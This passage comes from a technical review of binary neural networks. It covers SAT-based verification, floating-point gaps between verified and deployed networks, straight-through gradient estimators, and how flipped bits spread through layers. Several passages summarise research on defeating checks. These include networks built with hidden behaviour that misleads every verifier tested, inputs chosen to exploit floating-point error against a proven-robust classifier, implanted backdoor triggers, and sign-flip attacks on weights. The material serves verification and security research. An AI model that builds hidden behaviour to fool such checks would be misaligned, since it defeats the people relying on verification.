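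Cheng and colleagues came to the problem from hardware verification. They describe the binary network as a circuit, attach a second circuit that outputs 1 when the undesired behaviour occurs, and use standard chip-design software to turn the combination into clauses. Their main improvement is to share work between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on some of their inputs, the circuit can count the matches on those inputs once for both. If three neurons agree on 40 inputs, one shared count replaces three and saves 2 × 40 steps. Equal weights are common in binary networks but very rare in real-valued ones. Finding the best way to share is itself NP-hard, so they use a greedy search.

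Their queries tested whether an image could score highly in two classes at once, such as a stop sign and a priority-road sign. On one query about a digit network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, sharing cut the time from 136 seconds to 54. For a traffic-sign network with three layers of 1,000, the plain encoding ran out of memory on all four queries, but with sharing, each finished in under ten minutes. Sharing didn't always help. It lengthened one proof from 31 minutes to 41, and another query remained unanswered after 90 minutes with either encoding.

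These results make the method look somewhat better than it is. The score of a class is the number of inputs that match the output neuron's weights, and random inputs would match about half of them. Nine of the thirteen queries required scores of only 12 to 40 per cent in both classes, so it isn't surprising that the solver found such images. Two output neurons can both reach 90 per cent only if their weights agree on at least about 80 per cent of the inputs. If they agree on fewer, the last layer alone is enough to rule out such an image. The queries at 60 per cent were probably the hardest. With sharing, the solver needed nearly eleven minutes for that query on the digit network, and the only query it never answered was the 60 per cent one on a traffic-sign network. The experiments show that the encoding can handle networks of this size, but not that hard questions about them are tractable.

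### Properties other than robustness

Since the formula represents the whole network, we can combine copies of it and add conditions. Two networks are equivalent if no input gives them different outputs. To check this, we give both formulas the same input variables and add the condition o₁ ≠ o₂. Narodytska and colleagues propose this test for a network compressed to fit on a device. If we compare the exclusive-or network with a copy that treats Sign(0) as −1, the solver immediately finds a difference, because the two disagree on all four inputs.

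Narodytska and colleagues also define a formula for universal robustness, which requires that no single change to the pixels fools the network on more than a given share of a set of images. Jia and Rinard check a pair of networks that reject any input on which they disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both give the same wrong class. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of a pixel's range, attacks could succeed on 33.58 and 22.41 per cent of images for the two networks alone and on 17.21 per cent for the pair. These figures are exact for the test images, whereas a search for adversarial examples would give only lower bounds.

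Counting inputs, which Zhang and colleagues prefer to a yes-or-no answer, is also possible with a formula. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, count the inputs that satisfy a formula, and apply this to three questions:

- For robustness, they count the misclassified inputs within k bit flips of a given input. Two networks trained to resist adversarial examples turned out to be less robust by this measure than the plain network.
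- For implanted triggers, they fix the pixels of a pattern that an attacker has trained the network to obey and count how many settings of the other pixels lead to the attacker's chosen class. The share could differ a lot from the attack's success rate on test images.
- For fairness, they use two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in a sensitive feature, such as gender, and count the inputs for which the prediction stays the same. They can also count how often the change raises or lowers a predicted salary.

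Counting is harder than finding a single example. Baluta and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for binary networks, so they estimate the count. Their tool uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into small groups, counts one group with a SAT solver, and multiplies the result by the number of groups. The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level. For example, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a confidence of 90 per cent, a reported count of 900 means the true count is between 600 and 1,350 with at least that confidence.

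The guarantee covers the count, which may not be what the user cares about. The count gives equal weight to every combination of input bits, including the enormous number that look like noise or describe impossible people. So a network could treat nearly all combinations equally and still discriminate among real applicants. Baluta and colleagues suggest weighting the inputs by how likely they are, but leave that to future work.

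### Whether the proof covers the deployed network

Jia and Rinard's other argument for binary networks concerns floating-point arithmetic. Most verifiers for ordinary networks use real-number arithmetic, but the networks run in floating point, which rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in double precision if rounding goes downwards, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They prove that a verifier can correctly bound a network's real-number output and still fail to bound the output of the deployed program. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

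An attacker can also defeat the verification of a network they didn't build by choosing its input. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two ordinary image classifiers and checked them with a well-known exact verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Then they took the permitted input closest to misclassification and repeatedly changed its pixels by tiny random amounts. They tested 64 images with each of five standard routines for the same convolution, and in 82 of the 320 cases the program misclassified an input that the verifier had proved it would classify correctly. This happened for 32 of the 64 images with the fastest graphics-card routine but for only 8 with another. Because the images were deliberately made borderline, these rates don't apply to ordinary ones.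 The results show that a proof about the weights can be wrong for one software library and right for another.

One could instead verify the floating-point program itself, but this takes a lot of time and memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 right and 69 wrong in its best configuration. ESBMC made no mistakes in one configuration but ran out of time or memory on 750 tasks.

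A binary hidden layer largely avoids the problem because its pre-activations are whole numbers. Single-precision floating point represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so a program can add up to about 16.7 million terms of −1 and +1 in any order and get the same sum. In half precision the limit is 2,048 terms, which a large layer could exceed.

Whether a deployed neuron matches the formula also depends on how the device handles the threshold. If it stores the integer k, as Umuroglu and colleagues' hardware does, it makes exactly the comparison in the formula. If the program still evaluates batch normalisation in floating point, rounding could change the output of a neuron whose threshold is very close to a possible pre-activation. An engineer can list these neurons in advance, but the simplest fix is to deploy the integer thresholds.

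### Real-valued first and last layers

Binary networks rarely have binary inputs, so the first layer is a Boolean function only if its inputs can be encoded as true-or-false variables. Jia and Rinard do this by rounding each input to a whole number of steps of size s. If a pixel can be 3, 4 or 5 steps, they write it as 3 + t₁ + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are true-or-false variables, and add a clause that allows t₂ to be true only if t₁ is. The weights are still −1, 0 or +1, so the neuron still counts true literals, and the step size merges into the normalisation constants.

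This works, but the steps can be coarse. For their robustly trained networks, Jia and Rinard used a step of 0.61 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, so each pixel has only three possible values. On CIFAR-10 the step was 0.064, which gives seventeen values. No rounding gap remains if the camera outputs whole numbers, but if a program first rescales the pixels in floating point, a value halfway between two steps could be rounded up or down, and the verifier has to allow for both.

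The argument fails if the first layer has real-valued weights, as in many XNOR-Net designs. The weighted sum is then computed in floating point, so its value depends on the order of the additions, and a rounding error of a millionth can flip the sign activation from −1 to +1. A verifier could bound the error and treat every neuron whose sum falls within that bound of the threshold as undecided. Its proofs would then cover the deployed network, but some of its counterexamples might never occur, so it would no longer be exact. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound, as a more promising approach for ordinary networks, and it would also suit a real-valued first layer.

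A real-valued last layer causes less trouble, provided that only the scaling of the scores is real. Suppose class i has the score κsᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is a whole number, bᵢ is a constant for the class, and all the classes share the same positive scale κ. Class i then beats class c when

sᵢ − s_c > (b_c − bᵢ)/κ

The left side is a whole number, so we can round the right side and get another cardinality constraint. If each class had its own scale, the comparison would involve real multiples of the two sums, and this step would fail. Jia and Rinard therefore use one scale for all classes. Their small CIFAR-10 network was about half a percentage point more accurate with the shared scale than with separate ones, so the restriction doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

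The program must still choose the class with the highest score in the same way as the formula. Whole-number scores tie more easily than real-valued ones, and unequal constants bᵢ don't always prevent ties. Jia and Rinard's formula counts an input as an attack only if a wrong class scores strictly higher than the right one. If the deployed program breaks ties by choosing the first class in its list, it could misclassify an input whose right and wrong classes tie, even though the solver had proved the network robust.

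## The view that a surrogate gradient is good enough

People routinely use gradients to train binary networks, even though the true gradient is zero. Tarraf and colleagues consider gradient-based methods hard to apply to binary networks, yet they use the clipped straight-through estimator to model the training of the exclusive-or network. Training with a surrogate gradient can work well, and the latent-weight baseline in *Latent Weights Do Not Exist* (Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) reached 90.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random changes to the weights would almost never get a large network that far, so the surrogate gradient must carry some information about how the output depends on the weights.

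The same gradient is then a natural choice for attacks and saliency maps. Attackers already do something similar. *AdaSTE* (Le, Høier and colleagues, 2021) points out that the straight-through estimator is a special case of a known attack technique, which runs the real network in the forward pass and differentiates a smoother replacement in the backward pass.

The idea is much older than binary networks. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named it the straight-through estimator. That paper presented it as a heuristic for neurons with random outputs, and its best justification depends on that randomness.

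### One neuron with noise

Let s be a neuron's pre-activation after normalisation, with the threshold at zero. We add to s a random number u, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, before applying the sign activation.

1. The neuron outputs +1 when s + u is at least zero, so when u is at least −s.
2. If s is between −1 and 1, the values of u from −s to 1 cover a length of 1 + s out of a total length of 2. The probability of +1 is therefore (1 + s)/2.
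3. The average output is (1 + s)/2 − (1 − s)/2 = s.
4. If s is above 1 or below −1, the noise can't change the sign, and the output is always +1 or always −1.

The average output thus equals s between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Its derivative is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, the same derivative that the clipped straight-through estimator uses. For example, a neuron with s = 0.4 outputs +1 in 70 per cent of draws and averages 0.4. Raising s to 0.5 raises these figures to 75 per cent and 0.5.

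Other noise distributions give other surrogates. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020) show in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* that logistic noise gives the derivative of tanh, another popular choice. Yang and Aamodt (2025), in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, instead start from a surrogate and solve for the noise it implies. No noise distribution gives the unclipped estimator, whose derivative is 1 everywhere, because the average of outputs that are all −1 or +1 cannot keep rising past 1.

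### From one neuron to several layers

Training needs the effect of s on a loss L(h), which the rest of the network computes from the neuron's output h. With the same noise, and s between −1 and 1, the slope of the average loss is

(L(+1) − L(−1))/2

The estimator instead uses the derivative L′(h) at whichever value of h occurred. This matches the true slope if L is a straight line. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give L(h) = h² as a simple case where the estimate is wrong. The loss is 1 for both outputs, so its true slope in s is zero, but the estimator returns 2h, which is either +2 or −2 and averages 2s. With many neurons, the estimate is correct on average if the loss is linear in each neuron's output separately.

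Another layer of sign activations breaks this condition even when every neuron has noise. Suppose h feeds two neurons in the next layer, with normalised pre-activations h + 0.5 and 0.4h, and the network outputs the first neuron minus the second. The average output is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when h = +1 and −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 when h = −1, so the true slope in s is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35.

When h = +1, the first neuron's pre-activation is 1.5, so the estimator blocks that neuron's gradient and returns −0.4 from the second neuron alone. When h = −1, the estimator returns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. At s = 0.6, h is +1 in 80 per cent of draws, so the average estimate is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2. This has the wrong sign, and averaging over more draws would not correct it. The estimator uses the slope of the later layers at h = +1, but the only change h can make from +1 is a jump to −1.

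Bengio and colleagues had already warned that the estimator is biased, and that it has the right sign for a single layer but isn't guaranteed to through more layers. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a precise condition for one noisy layer. Let K bound how fast the partial derivatives of the loss can change. The average estimate is guaranteed to point in a direction that raises the loss, so that training can step the opposite way, only if the average derivative for every neuron is larger than K in absolute value. With typical random initial weights, K shrinks as 1/√n for a layer of n neurons, so wide layers help. Each additional layer adds another approximation.

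Bengio and colleagues derive an unbiased estimator, but the estimates from such methods tend to vary a lot from sample to sample. *MuProp* (2015) proposes another and reports that it did significantly better on certain tasks than the straight-through estimator, which the paper calls "biased but low-variance". In *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020), however, Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach found that biased methods could be more accurate when few samples were used. They studied deep networks with noise before each activation, and the difference grew with depth. But some of the estimators they tested had a good chance of giving a direction that did not reduce the loss.

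Deployed binary networks usually have no noise. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that the noise-free estimator approaches the noisy one as the noise becomes very unlikely to flip the neurons' outputs.

### The clipped-line network

The surrogate gradient also has an interpretation that doesn't require noise. Replacing each sign activation in the binary network with the clipped line gives a clipped-line network. If the binary network has one hidden layer and a real-valued output sum, the surrogate gradient of that sum equals the true gradient of the clipped-line network, except at the corners of the line.

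With more layers, this is only roughly right. The estimator blocks neurons in the second layer based on the binary network's sums, which differ from the clipped-line network's sums there. Yin and colleagues note that the surrogate gradient of a loss is generally not the gradient of any function.

Even with one hidden layer, the surrogate gradient describes the binary network only as far as that network and its replacement agree. A binary neuron and its clipped-line replacement give the same output when s is at least 1 or at most −1. Between those values their outputs differ by 1 − |s|, and the surrogate has a nonzero slope only in this range. If normalised pre-activations are roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 68 per cent of them fall there. The two networks can still make the same decision if the binary network's winning margin is larger than the combined effect of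 these differences on the score.

A standard surrogate can miss the whole function, as it does in the exclusive-or network, though this is an extreme case. The two hidden sums, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂, are negatives of each other, so the clipped-line neurons have opposite outputs and the output sum is zero for every input. The replacement network therefore computes a constant, and its gradient is zero. The binary network computes exclusive-or only because Sign(0) = +1 breaks the symmetry.

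### What the theorems about training assume

The true gradient for a single input is zero almost everywhere, but the average loss over a continuous range of inputs can still have a useful gradient. When the weights change slightly, a few inputs cross a threshold, and the average loss changes smoothly. Yin and colleagues ask whether the surrogate gradient points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of this average loss.

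They prove that it does under these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer with outputs of 0 or 1, and its weights are real numbers.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the training data are unlimited.
- A network of the same form generated the labels.
- The steps are small and the hidden weights stay away from zero.

The average loss then falls at every step if the surrogate is the derivative of a ReLU (zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones) or of a clipped ReLU. Training converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The unclipped estimator lacks this guarantee because its gradient does not approach zero near some local minima, so the loss can start to rise again.

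The choice of surrogate also mattered in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network with real-valued weights and 4-bit activations reached 91.24 per cent accuracy with the clipped ReLU surrogate, 86.59 with the plain ReLU and 54.16 with the unclipped estimator. When they continued training from a good solution with the unclipped estimator at a tiny learning rate, the training loss rose.

Recent theory drops some of these assumptions but adds others. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, does not assume that the inputs are normally distributed or that a network generated the labels. He studies the unclipped estimator in a two-layer network whose output weights are fixed and whose hidden weights all start at zero. If the network is wide enough (four neurons can be enough for a required margin of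 1), training is exactly subgradient descent (a form of gradient descent that tolerates corners) on a convex loss. This lets him bound how well the trained network generalises to new data. But, as Ying says, this convex loss is not the network's own loss. The setting is also very restrictive. The weights of every hidden neuron remain multiples of a single vector, so the trained network is a linear classifier and cannot compute exclusive-or.

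*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) analyses how many examples are needed to train networks with both binary weights and binary activations. According to Ying, its guarantees assume normally distributed inputs and labels from a hidden binary network whose weights training should recover. In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) find that, in the limit of very many dimensions, the error on new data plateaus and then drops sharply. None of these results covers a deep binary network trained on photographs.

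For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Yang and Aamodt, who quantise the weights, treat the straight-through gradient as mostly accurate but occasionally wrong in direction. They correct it by moving all the weights slightly in a direction that mixes the surrogate gradient with a random one, and measuring how the loss changes. This improved accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent on two standard image networks and by 1 to 8 per cent on two small vision transformers. Gains of that size suggest that the uncorrected gradient works fairly well for training, but that its errors lower accuracy somewhat.

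### Whether latent weights are weights

Helwegen and colleagues argue that ranking connections' importance by the size of their latent weights misinterprets those weights, even though the binary weights, all equal in size, can't provide a ranking. If the binary weights were a crude approximation of the latent ones, a trained network should do better when it runs on the latent weights, with its activations still binary. In their tests, accuracy was consistently comparable or lower, even after they recomputed the normalisation statistics.

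"Latent Weights Do Not Exist" interprets the size of a latent weight as inertia, meaning how much opposing gradient it takes to flip the binary weight. The paper's optimiser, Bop, uses no latent weights. It flips a binary weight when a running average of its gradient is strong enough and points towards a flip. Bop reached 91.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 90.9 per cent baseline. It still needs a surrogate gradient for the sign activations, so this result is evidence against latent weights but not against surrogate gradients.

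Shekhovtsov and Yanush replied with a section called "Latent Weights do Exist!". They model each binary weight as random during training. With uniform noise, a latent weight of 0.4 means the binary weight is +1 with probability 0.7. The usual update and clipping rules then amount to gradient descent on these probabilities, provided the program draws the binary weights at random. Le and colleagues mention a related justification from mirror descent, an optimisation method that also skips the derivative of the mapping from latent to actual weights.

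The two accounts differ on the mathematics of training, but neither supports reading a large latent weight as an important connection. In both, the weight's size describes how firmly training has settled on a sign, and the deployed network contains only that sign.

### Training directions and single decisions

Training succeeds, which shows that the surrogate gradient often gives a direction that lowers the loss on average. A saliency map has to be faithful to a single decision, which is a much stricter requirement. Suppose the true slopes for two quantities are 3 and −1, and the surrogate gives 1 and 2. The dot product, 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, is positive, so a small step against the surrogate still lowers the loss. But a saliency map based on the surrogate ranks the wrong quantity first and gives it the wrong sign.

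Training can also compensate for errors in the surrogate gradient in ways an explanation cannot, because errors on different examples can cancel and later steps can correct earlier ones. The theorems concern changes to the weights, averaged over many inputs, while a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and concerns changes to one input. The deployed network's true gradient with respect to that input is zero or undefined, so the surrogate has no informative gradient to approximate. Adding noise can create an informative gradient, but it describes the noisy network instead of the deployed one.

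A more basic problem is that the surrogate gradient depends on details that don't affect what the network computes. Shekhovtsov and Yanush observe that rescaling a pre-activation changes the gradient from a hand-designed surrogate but not the pre-activation's sign. Moving a threshold can also change the surrogate gradient without changing the network's output. The hidden sums in the exclusive-or network can only be −2, 0 or 2, so lowering both hidden thresholds from 0 to −1.5 changes no predictions. With the thresholds at 0, the surrogate gradient of the output sum with respect to each feature is zero on all four inputs.

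With thresholds at −1.5, the gradient at (−1, +1) is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. These values are exactly right, because flipping either feature lowers the output sum by 2. But at (−1, −1) the gradient is still zero for both features, although flipping either one reverses the prediction. So two networks that compute the same function on these inputs get different saliency maps, and one of them is right for only half the inputs.

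Surrogate gradients are easier to defend in attacks, because an attack doesn't need a faithful gradient. The attacker can run the real network on each candidate input and keep only those that change the prediction, so a poor gradient wastes time but never produces a false adversarial example. However, it can cause the search to miss real ones, which may make a network look more robust than it is. Jia and Rinard, for instance, found that directly applying a standard gradient-based robust training method did not produce binary networks that a verifier could prove robust.

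## How far a single flipped input or weight spreads

When one of its inputs or weights flips, a binary neuron's output either flips or stays the same. How far a single flip spreads therefore depends on how many neuron outputs it flips, and on how many of those changes affect later layers.

### A flip in the exclusive-or network

Flipping either input of the exclusive-or network always reverses its prediction, although one hidden neuron's output stays the same, as in the trace by Chan and colleagues. The effect of flipping a weight varies more. The table shows the predictions after three separate changes, with those that differ from the original in bold.

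| Input (x₁, x₂) | Original | Neuron 1's first input weight flipped | Neuron 1's output weight flipped | Sign(0) set to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** |
| (−1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | **−1** |
| (+1, −1) | +1 | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |
| (+1, +1) | −1 | −1 | **+1** | **+1** |

Flipping the input weight gives neuron 1 the weights (+1, +1). Its sum changes by 2 on all four inputs but crosses the threshold on only two of them. On (+1, +1), for example, the sum rises from 0 to +2 and the neuron's output stays at +1. The network now outputs +1 exactly when x₁ is −1, whatever the value of x₂. Flipping the output weight changes the output sum by 2 on every input, and the prediction changes on all of them except (−1, +1), where the sum rises from 0 to +2.

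The last column comes entirely from ties, since no weight has changed. Ties also play a part in the other two columns. The sums can only be −2, 0 or +2, so every change of 2 starts or ends at zero. Here are the same weight flips in a network that uses Sign(0) = −1 throughout:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | No flip | Neuron 1's first input weight flipped | Neuron 1's output weight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
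| (−1, −1) | +1 | +1 | **−1** |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | **+1** | **+1** |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (+1, +1) | +1 | **−1** | **−1** |

The flips still change two and three predictions, but on different inputs. So the weights determine how many predictions change, and the tie rule determines which ones. A designer can also avoid ties by lowering all three of the exclusive-or network's thresholds from 0 to −1. No sum can then equal its threshold, and the network's predictions stay the same.

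### A flip in a wide neuron

Every weight in the exclusive-or network is half of what a neuron reads, so large effects are no surprise. Consider instead a neuron with an odd number n of inputs and a threshold of zero, which takes a majority vote. One flipped input switches it only if the other n − 1 inputs split evenly between matches and mismatches. If each input matches its weight with probability ½, independently of the others, the probability of an even split is approximately

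√(2/(πn))

With random weights and n = 785 inputs (the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit plus one constant input to rule out ties), flipping one input has a 2.8 per cent chance of switching a neuron's output. Flipping a weight has the same chance of switching the one neuron it belongs to, but an input in a fully connected network feeds every neuron in the next layer. In a layer of 4,096 such neurons, flipping one input would switch about 117 on average.

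A flip changes the output of a binary neuron about as much, on average, as that of a neuron with the clipped-line activation, but the changes are rarer and larger. The sum of 785 random terms, each −1 or +1, has a standard deviation of 28, so one flip moves the normalised pre-activation by 2/28, or about 0.07. The clipped-line neuron's output changes by that amount about 68 per cent of the time, for an average change of 0.05. The binary neuron's output changes in only 2.8 per cent of cases, but each time by 2, for an average of 0.06.

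The averages are close, but the mean squared change is about 33 times larger for the binary neuron (0.114 against 0.0035). The next layer adds up the changes with weights of both signs, so many of them cancel, and the typical size of what remains depends on the mean square. Rare large changes therefore disturb the next layer more than frequent small ones with the same average.

### Spread through the layers of a random network

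We can calculate how fast flips spread in a network with very wide layers, random weights and thresholds of zero. Suppose two inputs to a layer differ in a fraction d of their positions.

1. The product of the two values is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so its average, which is the correlation between the inputs, is 1 − 2d.
2. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum for each input. With many random weights, the two sums are approximately normal and have the same correlation, 1 − 2d.
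3. Two such sums with correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π.
4. The fraction of neurons whose outputs differ is therefore arccos(1 − 2d)/π.

If 1 per cent of the inputs differ, 6.4 per cent of the first layer's outputs differ, then 16, 26 and 34 per cent in the next three layers. The fraction approaches 50 per cent, at which point the two patterns are no more alike than two random ones. When a small fraction d of a layer's inputs differ, about (2/π)√d of its outputs differ, so smaller differences grow by larger factors. A difference of 1 per cent grows about sixfold in one layer, and one of 0.01 per cent about 64-fold. The normal approximation is inaccurate when only a few inputs flip. For one flip among 785 inputs, it gives 2.3 per cent instead of 2.8.

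Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, give an equivalent formula for sign activations in terms of correlation. *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks* (2018) traces the rule for how distances change between layers to work by Amari in 1974 and by Amari and colleagues in 1977. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, later expressed this rule as a map between correlations that applies to many activation functions.

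Poole and colleagues found that in networks with smooth activations, similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer when weights are small and biases are strong, and move apart when weights are large. Blumenfeld and colleagues show that similar inputs cannot keep converging this way in a random sign network. The function that maps the inputs' similarity at one layer to their similarity at the next has infinite slope where the inputs are identical, so a small enough difference always grows.

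Biases limit the growth because they add the same amount to both sums. If the biases vary as much as the weighted sums do, then under Blumenfeld and colleagues' formula a difference of 1 per cent grows to 4.5, 9.6, 14 and 17 per cent over four layers and levels off at about 21 per cent.

We can treat weight errors the same way, because flipping a random fraction p of a layer's weights multiplies the correlation between the original and altered sums by 1 − 2p. With zero biases, identical inputs and 1 per cent of the weights flipped in every layer, the fractions of activations that differ after the first four layers are 6.4, 17, 28 and 36 per cent.

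Binarising the weights of a random real-valued network is a much larger change than flipping a single input or weight. According to *Large Deviation Analysis of Function Sensitivity in Random Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it rotates each neuron's weight vector by about 37 degrees, the angle whose cosine is √(2/π). In a sign network, this flips the outputs of about 21 per cent (37/180) of the first layer's neurons. The same paper found random ReLU networks more robust to binarisation. The size of the change is another reason not to verify a real-valued network and then deploy its binarised version.

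Trained networks may behave quite differently from random ones. Poole and colleagues call the random network a "null model", a baseline for comparing trained ones. Training can push the sums for realistic inputs away from the thresholds, and it makes the weights in different layers depend on one another, so the independence assumed in steps 2 and 3 fails. *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks* adds that real networks have finite width and depth, and that the theory's predictions for infinitely many layers contradict what a finite network can do.

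There is also indirect evidence. Blumenfeld and colleagues calculate that correlations in a random sign network settle with a depth scale of less than three layers, and that a network can usually be trained only up to some constant multiple of this depth. Yet researchers routinely train binary versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. This is probably possible in part because its shortcut connections, which the random model leaves out, carry signals around the layers.

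### How thresholds absorb changes

Each flipped input or weight changes a neuron's pre-activation a by 2. The neuron's output therefore switches only after about |a − τ|/2 flips move a toward the threshold τ, and smaller changes don't reach the next layer. Similarly, a latent weight can change during training without affecting the network's output until it crosses zero.

Several studies use this buffer to measure robustness. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) counts, for each neuron and input, the number T of weight signs that can flip without changing the neuron's output. To raise T, the method adds a penalty of max(0, b − T) to the training loss, so a neuron adds no penalty once its T reaches the chosen level b.

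In *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks*, Pfahler and Yayla (2021) measure the distance between a neuron's pre-activation and the threshold set by batch normalisation, and how unevenly importance is spread over the neurons. In their experiments, both measures were strongly related to how well a network tolerated bit errors.

The last layer can also tolerate some switched neurons without changing the predicted class. Suppose each class's score is a sum of terms of −1 and +1. Switching one neuron in the last hidden layer changes each score by 2, and so changes the winning class's lead by at most 4. A lead of 100 therefore survives any 24 switched neurons in that layer.

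Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, argue that this output margin governs how many bit errors a network can tolerate. They propose a training loss that pushes the scores apart, and test it on binary, 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit networks. At a bit error rate of 1 per cent, it improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent, but that is the best result across all their tests, so the gain for a typical binary network may be smaller. Injecting errors during training is slow and can reduce accuracy, and their method doesn't require it.

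### Random errors in stored weights

Studies of memory errors directly test how trained binary networks respond to weight flips. Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2019), in *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, wanted to store weights in resistive memory, where programming with less energy causes more errors. They simulated a handwritten-digit network with two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, they flipped random weights and measured accuracy on test images.

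Flipping 1 per cent of the weights raised the error rate on digits from 1.6 to 1.8 per cent and lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6 to 86.9 per cent. By the random-network calculation, the same flips would switch about 6 per cent of the neurons in the first hidden layer and 17 per cent in the second. Most predictions would still stay the same, because random switching shrinks all the class scores in about the same proportion. If 17 per cent of 4,096 neurons switch at random, a score of 1,000 falls to about 650, give or take 50. A small loss of accuracy therefore does not show that few hidden neurons switched, because the output layer averages over so many of them.

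With 15 per cent of the weights flipped, accuracy dropped to 62.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to 30.4 per cent on the digits. It seems odd that the easier task should suffer more. A formula in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) helps to explain this. If each of a neuron's n weights flips with probability p and its inputs are −1 or +1, the expected squared change in the pre-activation a is

4p(1 − p)n + 4p²a²

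The first term is random scatter, and the second is a systematic shift. Each flip reverses the sign of one term of the sum, so the sum shrinks on average to (1 − 2p)a. With 785 inputs and p = 1 per cent, the scatter is about 5.6, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 28 for random sums. At 15 per cent, the scatter is about 20 and the sum also shrinks by 30 per cent on average, while the threshold stays at its trained value.

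Large areas are black in almost every image of a handwritten digit, so a first-layer neuron's sum can be far from zero for every image. Suppose its sums and threshold are all around −300. Flipping 15 per cent of the weights moves the sums to around −210, and the neuron may then output +1 for every digit. Hirtzlin and colleagues give a similar explanation and observed such stuck neurons. They trained one network with 30 per cent of its weights flipped at random. When they tested it without errors, 48 per cent of its first-layer neurons always gave the same output, compared with 13 per cent with them.

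Training with errors lets the thresholds adapt. With 15 per cent errors in both training and testing, accuracy rose to 95.9 per cent on the digits and 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. On the digits, accuracy was highest when training and testing had the same error rate, so an engineer has to know roughly how unreliable the memory will be.

Binary weights have an advantage over ordinary ones when bits fail, because every flip changes a binary weight by exactly 2. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *From Arithmetic to Logic* notes that binary networks have no "explosive" failures of this kind, although a flip in a binary weight does more damage than one in the lowest bit of an 8-bit weight.

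Binary activations seem to help as well. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports tests of BIT, a language model with one-bit weights, with random errors in all its weight matrices. As the error rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent, accuracy fell by 12 per cent with 8-bit activations, 7 per cent with 4-bit activations and 3.7 per cent with one-bit activations. The paper attributes this to the same weight error changing the result more when the activations have more bits. But the one-bit version had the lowest accuracy of the three at error rates below 2 per cent, so its smaller drop may be partly due to its lower starting accuracy.

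### Deliberately chosen flips

The effect of random errors is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. If 28 random inputs of the earlier 785-input neuron are flipped, the changes partly cancel and typically move the sum by about 11, which switches a random neuron of this kind 12 per cent of the time. An attacker who chooses 28 inputs that all push the sum the same way moves it by 56, or two standard deviations, and can switch about 95 per cent of such neurons. The attacker can't usually do this to every neuron at once, since switching different neurons requires different flips, but switching a few important neurons may be enough.

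*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that flips the signs of selected weights. In a binarised ResNet-18, one flip reduced accuracy by 0.14 per cent, but two reduced it by 12.90 per cent, three by 60.71 per cent and ten by 96.50 per cent. The paper concludes that binarisation alone offers "negligible protection".

These numbers are surprisingly large for a network with millions of weights that all have the same size. This is probably partly because a convolutional filter uses each weight at every position in the image. A filter in the first layer may also have only 27 inputs (a 3 × 3 patch in three colours), in which case one flip would switch a majority neuron at about 15 per cent of positions. Many binary ResNets keep their first layer real-valued, and if this one did, the attack could have chosen large real weights there. The result would then show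 that the deployed network is fragile without showing that its binary layers are.

### Changes to the input in trained networks

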